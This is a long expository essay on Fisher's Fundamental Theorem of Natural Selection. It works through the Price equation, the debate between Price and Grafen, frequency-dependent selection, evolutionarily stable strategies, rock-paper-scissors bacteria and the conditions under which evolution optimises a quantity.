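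Types A and B are asexual and pass on their whole genotype, so all the variance in fitness between them contributes to the change in the mean. Their relative fitnesses each lie 0.111 from the mean, which makes the variance 0.0123. Mean absolute fitness rose from 1.35 to 1.367, an increase of 1.23%, exactly as predicted. The same calculation works with absolute fitness if we divide the variance by the mean. *Quantitative genetic study of the adaptive process* (Shaw and Shaw, 2013) uses this form for the rate of adaptation. The variance in absolute fitness is 0.0225, and dividing it by 1.35 gives the rise of 0.0167.

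But when fitness is measured relative to each generation's own mean, as in the earlier example, mean fitness stays at 1. Because the mean has risen, A's relative fitness falls from 0.889 to 0.878 and B's from 1.111 to 1.098. Weighted by A's and B's shares of the new generation, these losses average 0.0123. The second term of the Price equation is therefore −0.0123, which cancels the gain in the first term.

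The second term may be small enough to ignore for height, but for relative fitness it always cancels the first term completely, however faithfully parents pass on their genes. Morrissey and Bonnet express this by saying that the environment generally changes between generations and, for relative fitness, "necessarily changes". "Environment" here has the broad sense that Fisher gave it, and Price (1972) later divided the change in mean fitness into one part due to natural selection and another due to the environment in that sense.

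The predicted gain of 0.0123 is therefore relative to the mean fitness of the generation in which selection acted. If the parents' mean is set to 1, the offspring's mean is 1.0123. In the next generation the variance is 0.0119, in units 1.23% larger. Multiplying 1.0123 by 1.0119 gives a combined gain of 2.4%, which matches the rise in mean absolute fitness from 1.35 to 1.383 over the two generations.

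The multiplication works only while the absolute fitnesses of A and B stay the same. If bad weather had halved both by the third generation, the two predicted gains would not have changed, but mean absolute fitness would have fallen to 0.69.

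## The Fundamental Theorem: what selection does to mean fitness

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), Fisher wrote that "the rate of increase in fitness of any organism at any time" equals "its genetic variance in fitness at that time". He used "organism" to mean a species or population, and "genetic variance" to mean the additive genetic variance, the variance of breeding values. Basener and Sanford (2017), in *The fundamental theorem of natural selection with mutations*, reproduce the passage in which he compares his result with the second law of thermodynamics. He argued that both laws hold for large collections of units of any kind, and that both require some measurable quantity to keep increasing. He thought his own law held "the supreme position among the biological sciences".

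For four decades hardly anyone could follow the proof. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, quotes other writers who called it "recondite" and "entirely obscure". The 1958 edition of the book was even more confusing, because Fisher had apparently rewritten part of the argument and the publisher printed both versions, one after the other. Most readers assumed that "increase in fitness" meant the total change in a population's mean fitness.

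### The older reading

For asexual types with constant fitnesses, that assumption gives a correct result. Fisher worked in continuous time and measured fitness as a growth rate, m, which in the simplest case is a birth rate minus a death rate. A population of constant size has a mean growth rate of zero. If B has frequency p and A has frequency q, then

dp/dt = pq·[m(B) − m(A)]

The mean growth rate is M = q·m(A) + p·m(B). It changes only because p changes, so

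dM/dt = [m(B) − m(A)]·dp/dt = pq·[m(B) − m(A)]²

The right-hand side is the variance in growth rate. If we measure fitness as offspring per generation instead, mean fitness changes by the variance divided by the mean, as it did for A and B earlier. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) concludes that the theorem is therefore wrong for fitness in the ordinary sense. But Fisher stated it for growth rates, and Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, treats the version divided by the mean as the theorem's form for discrete generations.

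Sexual reproduction makes the total change harder to predict. Take one gene with two alleles, at frequencies p and q, in a population that mates at random. Let W₁₁, W₁₂ and W₂₂ be the constant absolute fitnesses of the three genotypes, and V the additive genetic variance in fitness. Over one generation,

ΔW̄ = (V/W̄) × [1 + pq(W₁₁ − 2W₁₂ + W₂₂)/(2W̄)]

The fraction in the square brackets is zero if the mixed genotype's fitness lies exactly halfway between the other two. It can be negative, but never below −½, because the mixed genotype alone contributes 2pqW₁₂ to W̄. Mean fitness therefore rises by at least half of V/W̄, so it can't fall.

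In the example of the gardener who pulled up every short plant, plants without a T allele have a fitness of 0 and the rest have a fitness of 1, so mean fitness starts at 0.75. V/W̄ is 0.167 and the term in square brackets is 0.833, so mean fitness rises by their product, 0.139, to 0.889. For one gene with random mating and constant fitnesses, the older reading therefore gives the correct direction of change and roughly the correct amount.

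### How mean fitness can fall

The mating system alone can change how much mean fitness rises. Grafen, adapting an example by Ewens and Sabin Lessard, considers three genotypes with fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 and frequencies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. V/W̄ is 0.011. If the organisms mate at random, mean fitness rises by 0.007 in the first generation. If they all self-fertilise, it rises by 0.022. The allele frequencies change by the same amount in both cases, but the two mating systems distribute the alleles differently among the genotypes.

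With two or more genes, mean fitness can go down. Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, list some of the conditions under which mean fitness rises by exactly the additive variance. Different genes must not interact in their effects on fitness, alleles of different genes must not be statistically associated, and fitness must not depend on how common each type is. They also cite a 1964 model by P.A.P. Moran in which mean fitness falls because two linked genes interact.

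Recombination can lower mean fitness, as an extreme case shows. Suppose organisms carry one copy of each gene, and one gene has alleles G and g while another has H and h. Half the population is GH and half is gh, and both have a fitness of 1. Gh and gH have a fitness of 0. Mating is random and recombination is free, so each offspring inherits its allele for one gene independently of its allele for the other. Half of all matings pair a GH with a gh, and half the offspring of those matings are Gh or gH. A quarter of the new generation therefore has a fitness of 0, and mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.75.

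All four alleles still have a frequency of 0.5. The parents all had the same fitness, so under the older reading, the mean should not change. Selection does not restore mean fitness, because removing every Gh and gH leaves equal numbers of GH and gh, whose matings produce Gh and gH in the same proportion again. Fitness now has a large variance, 0.1875, but none of it is additive, because carriers of G do no better on average than carriers of g.

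### Price's decomposition

Cases like this led Ewens (1989), in *An interpretation and proof of the fundamental theorem of natural selection*, to take up an interpretation that Price had published 17 years earlier. Price argued that Fisher meant only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from changes in allele frequencies, not the total change. Just before stating the theorem, Fisher refers to the increase in fitness "due to all changes in gene ratio" (allele frequencies). He had no symbol for a partial change, so he described it in words, and he often left out crucial ones, such as "produced by Natural Selection".

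Price writes mean fitness as

M = ΣbQ

Q is an allele's frequency, and b is its average effect on fitness, scaled so that the sum over all alleles equals the population's mean. If primes mark the values a moment later, the total change is Σb′Q′ − ΣbQ. Adding and subtracting ΣbQ′ splits it in two:

ΔM = (ΣbQ′ − ΣbQ) + (Σb′Q′ − ΣbQ′)

The first bracket combines the new frequencies with the old effects, and is the partial change that Fisher attributed to natural selection. The second bracket keeps the new frequencies and replaces the old effects with the new ones. Fisher attributed this part to the environment. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, points out that the split is the product rule of calculus applied to changes of any size.

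The first bracket equals the additive genetic variance. An allele's change in frequency is the covariance between relative fitness and the allele's frequency within each individual. Multiplying each covariance by the allele's average effect and summing over alleles gives the covariance between relative fitness and the breeding value for fitness, which reduces to a variance as before.

Now suppose A and B swap fitnesses immediately after one generation of selection, so that A's fitness is 1.5 and B's is 1.2. In an asexual population, the types take the place of the alleles.

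| Frequencies | Fitnesses | Mean fitness | Change (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: A 0.5, B 0.5 | Old: A 1.2, B 1.5 | 1.350 | |
| New: A 0.444, B 0.556 | Old: A 1.2, B 1.5 | 1.367 | +0.017 from selection |
| New: A 0.444, B 0.556 | New: A 1.5, B 1.2 | 1.333 | −0.033 from the environment |

The total change in mean fitness is −0.017. The theorem correctly gives the gain of 0.017 in the second row, but that row combines the new frequencies with the old fitnesses, and no actual population had both.

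If selection had not acted, the exchange would have left the mean at 1.35, because A and B were equally common. The mean fell because selection had just increased the frequency of the type that was about to become less fit. Fisher's method assigns this loss to the environment. If we instead weight the change in frequencies by the new fitnesses, selection contributes −0.017 and the environment contributes nothing. Both calculations give the correct total, but selection's share is always non-negative only in Fisher's, which uses the old fitnesses.

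Price concluded that selection always acts to improve a population for the conditions that existed an instant earlier. Because the standard of fitness keeps changing, he thought mean fitness (M) was "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase".

Fisher's "environment" includes crowding, other species and the effects of gene combinations, as well as the weather. He wrote in 1941 that a change in the proportions of the genes is itself a change in the environment. The whole loss of 0.25 in the GH and gh population is therefore environmental in his sense, even if the population's surroundings stayed the same. In the gardener's plot, selection contributes +0.167, and the environment contributes −0.028 because the average effect of T falls.

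This broad definition makes the theorem very general. Price found that it requires little more than a large population and alleles that enter eggs and sperm in fair proportions. Grafen adds that it holds for any mating system and any number of interacting genes. Basener and Sanford maintain that the genes must not interact at all, but that condition belongs to the older reading. Their complaint that Fisher's mathematics leaves out mutation is better founded, because selection eventually uses up the variance if no new variants arise. They also say Fisher believed that mutation would let fitness increase without limit, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about the total change.

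### Fisher's balance equation

Fisher argued that M must stay close to zero, because no species can keep growing or shrinking for long. Ten pages after the theorem, he set out an equation for the total change. With V for the additive genetic variance in fitness, it reads

dM/dt = V − D − M/C

D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, for example because the climate changes or competitors improve. The last term represents crowding, which has a weaker effect when the constant C is larger.

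Fisher's crowding term contains the population's growth rate, M, where one would expect its size. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, explains that the term fits a standard model in which crowding lowers everyone's growth rate by log(n/n₀)/C, where n is the population size and n₀ is a reference size. Since log n increases at the rate M, the burden of crowding increases at the rate M/C.

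Suppose V is 0.012 per generation, D is 0.010 and C is 5. M then settles at 0.01. Each generation, selection adds 0.012 to mean fitness, deterioration removes 0.010 and crowding removes 0.002. Mean fitness stays constant while the population grows by about 1% per generation. This matches Fisher's expectation that any surplus of improvement over deterioration would mainly produce a larger population, not a higher mean fitness.

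Frank and Slatkin apply the same reasoning to clutch size in birds. In many populations, clutch size is heritable and birds that lay more eggs seem to have higher fitness, yet the average clutch does not appear to grow. They use a model by Fred Cooke and colleagues in which a bird's clutch depends on the size of its territory and on how many eggs it can raise per unit of area. Suppose 50 pairs share 100 hectares and each pair can raise two eggs per hectare, so the average clutch is four. If selection increases their efficiency to 2.2 eggs per hectare, the average clutch rises to 4.4 at first. Once the population grows to 55 pairs, the average territory shrinks to 1.82 hectares and the average clutch returns to four.

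This can happen even if the population does not grow. If selection favours aggressive birds because they win larger territories, each bird's rivals also become more aggressive. The total area is unchanged, so the average territory stays the same size.

### Grafen's completion

Fisher treated V and D as constants. Grafen's 2020 model lets them vary. It follows a trait, such as body size, whose values form a bell curve. Growth rate is highest at an optimum and falls with the square of the distance from it. The optimum moves at a steady speed v, as it might in a warming climate, and the population's mean trails behind it by a distance d. G is the genetic variance of the trait, mutation adds to that variance at a rate U, and τ² is larger when selection is weaker. In this notation, Grafen's equation is

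dM/dt = d²G/τ⁴ − vd/τ² − M/C + G²/(2τ⁴) − U/(2τ²)

The last column of the table gives the value of each term for a population at steady state, with τ² = 10, G = 1, v = 0.05, U = 0.1 and d = 0.5.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d²G/τ⁴ | Additive genetic variance in fitness, Fisher's V | +0.0025 |
| −vd/τ² | Deterioration of the environment, Fisher's D | −0.0025 |
| −M/C | Crowding | 0 |
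| G²/(2τ⁴) | Non-additive genetic variance in fitness | +0.0050 |
| −U/(2τ²) | New mutations | −0.0050 |

Selection moves the trait by 0.05 units per generation indefinitely, and mean fitness never changes. If the optimum moved twice as fast, the population would trail it by twice the distance. With C at 5, the population would settle at a size about 17% smaller, but its mean fitness would again be zero, so someone who measured only M could not tell the two populations apart.

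The first three terms correspond to Fisher's, although D now depends on the population's position. If the optimum moves towards the population, d is negative and the "deterioration" raises mean fitness.

Fisher's equation lacks the last two terms. Mutation spreads the trait out, which on balance puts more individuals far from the optimum. Selection against both extremes narrows the spread again and so raises mean fitness, but it does this by changing which alleles occur together, and the theorem includes only changes in allele frequency. Grafen concludes that the theorem covers only directional selection, which pushes a trait one way. But his equation is much less general than the theorem, because it assumes a single trait, bell-shaped distributions and one particular relationship between the trait and fitness.

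### What the theorem is worth

Price judged the theorem to be correct but less important than Fisher had believed. He considered it a defect that Fisher counted gene interactions as part of the environment. He thought the shifting standard of fitness was "a much graver defect", because it means M always tends to increase yet stays near zero. He called for a theorem about fitness "defined in terms of some fixed standard". Ewens also found the theorem mathematically correct but of less biological value than Fisher had claimed.

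An optimisation target needs a fixed standard. The theorem has one within a single step, because it weights the old and new allele frequencies by the same average effects. The next step uses a new set of effects, so the gains from successive steps are in different units, and their sum does not show how far the population has improved by any one measure.

Fisher did not claim that selection always increases mean fitness. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, traces this misunderstanding largely to Sewall Wright, who pictured a population climbing a landscape whose height is its mean fitness and cited Fisher's theorem in support. Fisher objected in 1941 that Wright's equation treated selection as though it depended on the average condition of the species, when selection acts on individuals. In 1958 he denied that he had ever written about mean fitness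 in Wright's sense. Wright's landscape requires a potential function, a quantity that depends on the state of the population and never decreases. Fisher wrote that the existence of such a function "is not a general property of natural populations", but arises only in the special cases that Wright had considered. One such case is a single gene with random mating and constant fitnesses.

According to Frank, Fisher wanted to isolate selection as a force. The preface to Fisher's book opens, "Natural Selection is not Evolution." Gravity pulls a leaf down even while the wind lifts it, and a physicist can state the law of gravity without predicting where the leaf will land. Similarly, the theorem gives the strength and direction of selection's influence on mean fitness, whatever other forces are acting.

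In his 2018 paper, Grafen answers both of Price's complaints. On gene interactions, he proposes the test that a measure of selection must be zero when all individuals have the same fitness. Suppose the values 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 in his example were heights in metres and had no effect on fitness. Random mating would lower mean height by 0.004 metres in the first generation, and self-fertilisation would raise it by 0.010. Selection can't cause either change, because all individuals have the same fitness. When the values are fitnesses, the same reshuffling of alleles accounts for most of the difference between the total change and Fisher's partial change. Grafen therefore thinks Fisher was right to exclude it.

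Grafen replies that the fixed standard Price wanted may not exist. A new competitor, or a mutation that spreads through a pathogen, changes what counts as good design in the organisms it affects. Grafen thinks a theorem about selection should reflect this.

The first reply works well for changes caused by mating. It is less convincing when selection itself alters the average effects, as in the gardener's plot, where T lost some of its advantage only because selection had made it common. Grafen's later model also contains a regular effect of selection on mean fitness that Fisher's definition leaves out. The second reply gives a good reason for the standard to shift, but it does not provide a fixed standard. Grafen and Price agree that the standard shifts but disagree about whether that is a flaw in the theorem.

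Frank (2026) says there is "no resolution" between people who find it misleading to isolate a force from its system and people who find it useful, and he recommends understanding both views. He also points out that economists use the same algebra to divide a wage gap between two groups into a part due to differences in education and a part due to differences in pay for the same education. Fisher cared about the first kind of term, whereas economists often care more about the second because it may reveal discrimination. Economists have also worked for decades on which group to use as the reference. The same problem arises when A and B exchange fitnesses, because selection's share was +0.017 by the old standard and −0.017 by the new one.

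A proposal by Yu, Hui and colleagues (2025) partly provides what Price requested. In *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic*, they model a finite population under weak selection, with two types whose success depends on how common each is. Mean fitness can fall in this model, so they divide the probability that the population reaches a given frequency by the probability that it would have done so through drift alone. To a good approximation over short periods, this ratio doesn't depend on how long the population takes to reach that frequency, and in large populations its expected value does not decline.

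The ratio ranks frequencies by a fixed standard as long as the rules of the interaction stay the same. But it measures how strongly selection favours a path over drift, not how well the organisms survive or reproduce. The model also has only two types, so the population can only move along a line. With three types, selection can carry a population round in a circle, and no score can keep rising all the way round.

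## When the population's own composition changes what is fit

In the earlier example, something outside the population had to make A and B exchange fitnesses. Selection alone can also change which traits are fit, because each individual's environment includes the other members of the population. Fitness is density-dependent if it changes with the number of individuals, and frequency-dependent if it changes with how common each type is. When fitness is frequency-dependent, selection can steadily lower mean fitness.

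### A population that lowers its own mean fitness

Suppose an asexual population consists of cooperators, which reduce their own fitness by helping others, and defectors, which accept help but give none. If the frequency of cooperators is x, a cooperator has an absolute fitness of 1 + 2x and a defector has 1.5 + 2x, because everyone gains 2x from the help available and cooperators lose 0.5 by helping. Mean fitness is then 1.5 + 1.5x.

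| Frequency of cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.444 | 1.889 | 2.389 | 2.167 |
| Almost 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

One generation of selection takes the population from the second row to the third. Cooperators fall from 0.5 to 0.5 × 2/2.25, or 0.444, and mean fitness falls from 2.25 to 2.167. Fisher's partial change is +0.028, because defectors were fitter by the old standard and are now more common. But with fewer cooperators, every individual receives 2 × 0.056 less help, so the change in the standard contributes −0.111.

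The same thing happens in every later generation, because defectors are always 0.5 ahead. A population that starts with 99% cooperators has 99% defectors after 42 generations. As cooperators go from nearly all of the population to nearly none, the partial changes add up to +0.5 and the changes in the standard add up to −2. Mean fitness falls from 3 to 1.5, even though the Fundamental Theorem holds at every step and the climate, the food supply and all other species stay the same.

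### Invasion fitness and stable strategies

Biologists can often work out where such a process will end without following each generation. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, credits Richard Lewontin with bringing game theory into biology in 1961. John Maynard Smith and George Price, whose equation appeared earlier, introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, in 1973. A strategy is a way of behaving, such as "always cooperate" or "cooperate half the time". Let w(y, x) be the fitness of an individual with strategy y when it interacts with one that has strategy x. Then x* is an ESS if, for every alternative y, either

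w(x*, x*) > w(y, x*)

or

w(x*, x*) = w(y, x*) and w(x*, y) > w(y, y)

In the first case, a mutant does worse against residents than residents do against each other. In the second, a mutant does as well against residents as they do against each other, but residents do better against mutants than mutants do against each other. Either way, a rare mutant has lower average fitness than the residents and cannot spread.

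A defector has a fitness of 1.5 when it meets another defector, while a cooperator has only 1, so defection is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Cooperation is not an ESS, because a defector gets 3.5 when it meets a cooperator, while another cooperator gets only 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The stable population consists entirely of defectors, and it has a lower mean fitness than any population that includes cooperators.

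Other payoffs lead to a stable mixture. Suppose two cooperators get 2.5 each and two defectors get 1 each, while in a mixed pair the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 1.5. Each type now does better than the other when it is rare. The ESS is to cooperate half the time, and an equal mix of pure cooperators and pure defectors is also stable. Mean fitness in that mix is 2, compared with 2.5 in a population of only cooperators. Selection moves the population away from the higher figure because a defector among cooperators gets 3.

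Because most organisms do more than meet in pairs, theorists use a more general measure called invasion fitness, which is the long-run growth rate of a rare type in the environment that the resident type has created. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, point out that a resident's own invasion fitness must be zero, since its numbers neither fall to nothing nor grow forever. If crowding divides every fitness by the number that keeps the resident population constant, that number is 3 among cooperators, so a rare defector has a fitness of 3.5/3 and an invasion fitness of ln(1.167), or 0.154. Among defectors the number is 1.5, and a rare cooperator has an invasion fitness of ln(0.667), or −0.405.

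An ESS therefore maximises invasion fitness in the environment it creates. In the environment that defectors create, for example, defectors have an invasion fitness of 0 and cooperators a lower one. Gyllenberg and colleagues use this to explain why models that treat evolution as optimisation often predict animals' traits well, even though they call the method flawed. Researchers usually measure the environment in which the animals already live, and the ESS is the best strategy there. Such a model can't predict where evolution will lead if fishing or global warming alters that environment, because the environment will then keep changing as the animals evolve.

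The same distinction resolves a puzzle that Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) describe in *When Does Evolution Optimise?* Biologists often write that evolution maximises an individual's lifetime number of offspring, then add that crowding keeps this number at 1. Both statements can be true if the residents leave one offspring each and any other type in their environment would leave fewer.

Sexual populations may not reach an ESS quickly. If the fittest genotype carries two different alleles, it cannot breed true, and selection maintains a mixture of fitter and less fit genotypes. Van Cleve notes that a new allele will spread and replace both of the others if it gives its carriers the higher fitness whichever allele it is paired with. Over long periods, populations that resist every such mutation tend to be those with ESS traits.

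### Bacteria without a best strain

Defectors outcompete cooperators in any mixture, so we can at least rank the two types, but we cannot rank three strains of *Escherichia coli* bacteria. Producers carry genes for a toxin called a colicin and for immunity to it. A few of them burst and release the toxin, which kills sensitive cells. Resistant cells have altered surface proteins that protect them from the colicin but take up nutrients less well, so they grow more slowly than sensitive cells. They still outgrow producers, because carrying the toxin genes slows producers' growth even more. Sensitive cells therefore beat resistant cells, resistant cells beat producers, and producers beat sensitive cells.

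Researchers grew pairs of these strains together in liquid for 24 hours and compared their growth on a logarithmic scale. Resistant cells grew 0.59 times as much as sensitive cells and 1.91 times as much as producers. If each strain had one fixed fitness, sensitive cells would grow about 3.2 times as much as producers (1.91/0.59), but the producers' colicin kills the sensitive cells.

The researchers then grew all three strains together in three settings. In the first, they shook the bacteria in a flask of liquid. In the second, the bacteria grew on the surface of a plate, and every day the researchers used a piece of velvet to transfer them to a fresh plate, which preserved the spatial pattern of the colonies. In the third, they also used plates, but pressed each one onto the velvet several times at different angles to scramble the pattern.

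All three strains survived on the undisturbed plates for the whole week-long experiment, about 66 bacterial generations. Photographs showed patches of resistant cells advancing into patches of producers, which were advancing into patches of sensitive cells. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, sensitive cells and producers fell below detectable numbers and only resistant cells remained. The resistant strain is still not the best of the three, because sensitive cells would outgrow it if they were reintroduced.

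The outcome of a contest can also depend on starting numbers. In the researchers' simulation of a well-mixed population, producers displaced sensitive cells only if producers were common enough to release plenty of toxin. When producers were rare, they benefited too little from the toxin to offset the burden of carrying its genes.

The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* reports that Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley found evidence of a similar dynamic in mouse intestines, although other researchers were not convinced. Fitness also does not always follow a fixed order over time. For example, some yeast lineages lose to their own ancestors.

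Gyllenberg and colleagues prove that one such cycle is enough to rule out a fixed ranking of types. Such a ranking would give each type a score, and a type could invade another only if its score was higher. If producers can invade sensitive cells, resistant cells can invade producers, and sensitive cells can invade resistant cells, sensitive cells would need a score higher than their own.

### When mean fitness is a potential function

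A ranking of types orders the strains themselves, but an optimisation target has to rank whole populations. The potential function that Wright's landscape requires would do this, and its slope would also determine which way the population moves. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, ask when mean fitness is such a function. They use the replicator equation, the standard continuous-time model of selection:

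duᵢ/dt = uᵢ(fᵢ − M), with fᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼuⱼ

Here uᵢ is the frequency of type i, fᵢ is its fitness, M is mean fitness and aᵢⱼ is the payoff to type i when it meets type j. Since M = Σuᵢfᵢ, the product rule gives

dM/dt = Σ fᵢ(duᵢ/dt) + Σ uᵢ(dfᵢ/dt)

The first sum is the variance in fitness, which is Fisher's partial change. The second is the change in the standard. If the two partners in any encounter receive the same payoff (aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ), the two sums are equal. Mean fitness then rises at a rate of twice the variance and is a potential function.

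This explains the well-behaved case of one gene with random mating and constant fitnesses. We can treat the two alleles in a genotype as partners that both receive the fitness of the organism carrying them. Under these conditions, mean fitness even climbs as steeply as possible, which is Kimura's maximum principle. But the principle holds exactly only if we measure the distance between populations so that a given change in frequency counts for more when the type is rare.

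When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 3.5. With these payoffs, the second sum is −4 times the first. Suppose instead that they split the total equally, so that each gets 2.25, and the other payoffs stay the same. Mean fitness is still 1.5 + 1.5x for every value of x. But a cooperator now has a fitness of 2.25 + 0.75x and a defector has 1.5 + 0.75x, so cooperators take over and mean fitness rises to 3.

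Two populations can have the same landscape of mean fitness and move across it in opposite directions. Bratus and colleagues explain this by splitting any table of payoffs into a symmetric part, which gives both partners the same payoff, and a part in which one partner gains what the other loses. These gains and losses cancel out of the mean, but they still affect which type spreads.

Even a population that settles into a stable mixture may not reach its highest possible mean fitness. In one of Bratus and colleagues' examples, three types help one another in a ring: type 1 helps type 2, type 2 helps type 3, and type 3 helps type 1. Types 1, 2 and 3 receive help of strength 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 respectively. Mean fitness is highest, at 0.101, when their frequencies are about 0.27, 0.38 and 0.35. But if all three types are present, selection always takes the population to frequencies of about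 0.33, 0.28 and 0.39, where mean fitness is 0.098. Mean fitness therefore falls in a population that starts at the maximum. The stable mixture has the highest mean fitness only if all three strengths are equal.

Bratus and colleagues also state that an evolutionarily stable equilibrium must be a local peak of mean fitness. The equal mixture of cooperators and defectors described earlier is a counterexample. It is evolutionarily stable, but mean fitness would rise if cooperators became slightly more common.

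### The condition of Metz, Mylius and Diekmann

Selection might still maximise some quantity other than mean fitness. Metz and colleagues look for an optimisation principle, which they define as a score ψ, assigned to each type, that evolution maximises whatever types are possible. Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that if the score didn't have to work for every set of possible types, anyone could find where evolution ends and choose a function with its maximum there. They call such functions "totally uninformative".

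Metz and colleagues prove that an optimisation principle exists if and only if the environment acts in an effectively one-dimensional way. The environment here means everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction. It may include food, weather, parasites and rivals, but their combined effect on whether a type grows or shrinks must come down to a single number, φ, and a higher φ must be better for every type. The condition then takes a simple form: the invasion fitness of type X in environment E is positive, negative or zero according to the sign of

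ψ(X) + φ(E)

ψ measures how well a type copes, and φ measures how good the environment is. A resident X has an invasion fitness of zero, so it must bring φ to −ψ(X). A rare type Y then grows if ψ(Y) − ψ(X) is positive, which means that it can invade only if it copes better. Once Y has taken over, φ falls to −ψ(Y). Each successful invader therefore leaves a worse environment than the one it entered. Metz and colleagues call φ a "pessimisation principle", because evolution minimises it. Gyllenberg and colleagues describe the end point as "the worst attainable world", occupied by the type that can just cope with it.

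In one of Metz and colleagues' examples, birds compete for nest sites. Suppose there are 100 sites, each bird with a site raises 3 young, and half of all birds, old and young, survive the winter. Birds without a site leave the population. Each spring, 0.5 × 100 × 4 = 200 birds compete for the 100 sites, so each has a 50% chance of breeding. A rare mutant that raises 4 young has a growth factor of 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25 a year and takes over. The number of competitors then rises to 250, and the chance of getting a site falls to 40%. The number of young a breeding bird can raise always goes up, but each bird again only replaces itself on average.

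Competition for a single resource is the best-studied case. Ecologists grow algae or bacteria in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of nutrients and outflow of liquid. Each type has a concentration of the limiting nutrient, called R*, at which its growth balances its losses. Suppose one alga has an R* of 5 units and another has an R* of 3. The first alga, growing alone, draws the nutrient down to 5. The second can still grow at that level, so it increases until the nutrient falls to 3, and the first dies out. This happens even if the first alga grows much faster when nutrients are plentiful.

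The type that can survive at the lowest resource concentration therefore wins, so evolution minimises that concentration. Metz and colleagues cite laboratory experiments from 1976 and 1980 that support this. The rule is less reliable if young and old individuals use the resource differently, because population size can then cycle. Types may respond differently to the timing of good and bad periods, and the average concentration does not capture those differences.

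When each type's fitness depends only on the total number of individuals, and crowding harms every type, evolution maximises that number. Suppose one type has a fitness of 3 − n/100 and another has 2 − n/300, where n is population size. The first is fitter below 150 individuals, but it stops growing at 200, where the second has a fitness of 1.33. The second takes over and raises the population to 300. This rule does not apply to Haldane's caterpillars, because their fitness depends on the abundance of their parasite.

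Evolution can maximise a quantity that is not a familiar measure of fitness. In a model of populations that boom and crash, Metz and colleagues give each type a reproductive rate a in an empty environment, a sensitivity to crowding b, and an amount c that each individual adds to the crowding. Evolution in this model maximises ln(a)/b. A type with a = 10 and b = 1.25 scores 1.84 and displaces one with a = 20 and b = 2, which scores 1.50, even though the second type reproduces twice as fast in an empty environment. The value of c does not affect which type wins, because all types experience the same crowding.

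A population of only cooperators and defectors also satisfies the condition. Defectors can invade cooperators but not vice versa, so a ranking with defection on top works. The frequency of defectors rises in every generation, and an experimenter who had measured both fitnesses could have predicted this. That frequency is a well-defined quantity that selection increases, even though mean fitness halves.

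No ranking works with the payoffs that produce a stable mixture, because each type can invade the other when rare. A ranking also fails if neither type can invade the other, as with producers and sensitive cells in the well-mixed simulation, or if the types can invade one another in a cycle. Gyllenberg and colleagues show that these are the only ways a ranking can fail, given mild assumptions about continuity and careful treatment of ties.

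Theoretical work suggests that evolution rarely meets the condition. According to Kisdi and Geritz (2016), optimisation models are those with a single feedback variable to which population growth always responds in the same direction. Gyllenberg and colleagues consider this a very special case mathematically, and suspect that textbooks are full of such models because simple models are easier to solve. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) cite several studies showing that evolution "only rarely" optimises populations or larger systems. These are mainly conclusions about models, so we cannot infer from them what share of natural populations comes close enough to one-dimensional feedback for an optimisation principle to be useful.

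### A function that never decreases

A theorem in *Extinction scenarios in evolutionary processes* (Roitershtein, Rastegar and colleagues, 2019) seems to restore an optimisation target to almost every population. It covers any rule that turns one generation's type frequencies into the next generation's, provided that a small change in the first produces only a small change in the second. Under such a rule, some function h of the frequencies never decreases, and it rises from every state except those to which the population could return with the help of arbitrarily small disturbances. This holds even when a type's fitness depends on the frequencies. The proof applies a general result of Charles Conley's about dynamical systems.

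Roitershtein and colleagues then interpret h as mean fitness. Multiplying every type's fitness by the same factor does not affect frequencies, so we can divide each fitness by the population mean and multiply it by h, which makes the new mean h.

For cooperators and defectors, h could be 1 plus the frequency of defectors. At x = 0.5, h is 1.5, so a cooperator's new fitness is 2/2.25 × 1.5 = 1.333 and a defector's is 1.667. These values are no longer numbers of offspring, but they give the same next generation as the originals, with cooperators at 0.444. In that generation, the new mean fitness rises from 1.5 to 1.556, while the average number of offspring falls from 2.25 to 2.167.

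The function h is also less informative when selection is cyclical. If a population returns to an earlier state, h must stay the same throughout the cycle, since it can't fall and has to end where it began. In some cases h must be constant everywhere, although Roitershtein and colleagues describe it as non-constant. In one of their own examples, the frequencies change so chaotically that a single path comes arbitrarily close to every possible state, so h must rank every population equally.

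The theorem also describes populations so large that chance has no effect. In a finite population without mutation, chance eventually eliminates all types but one, and Roitershtein and colleagues show that this can lower the expected value of h.

Where h does vary, it meets the first two requirements for a target, because it ranks states by a fixed standard and selection tends to increase it. The third requirement, that nobody chooses the target afterwards to fit what happened, is harder to judge. Using h is better than numbering a population's states in the order they occurred, because h depends on the rule of change rather than on one particular history. If biologists had measured that rule beforehand, they could also work out h beforehand. But to construct h they would need to know where every state leads, and they could then predict the population's path without it. Roitershtein and colleagues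 acknowledge that their construction is not explicit enough for practical use.

An optimisation principle of the kind Metz and colleagues describe can predict the outcome of contests that nobody has yet observed. Ecologists can measure R* for two algae grown separately and predict which will win when they meet, and both measurements remain valid if a third alga arrives to compete for the same nutrient. A function chosen to fit the dynamics may stop working when a new type arrives. In a population of sensitive and resistant bacteria, the frequency of sensitive cells always rises, so it could serve as h. If producers arrive and the population can then complete the cycle, that function no longer works, and its replacement must have the same value at every state on the cycle.

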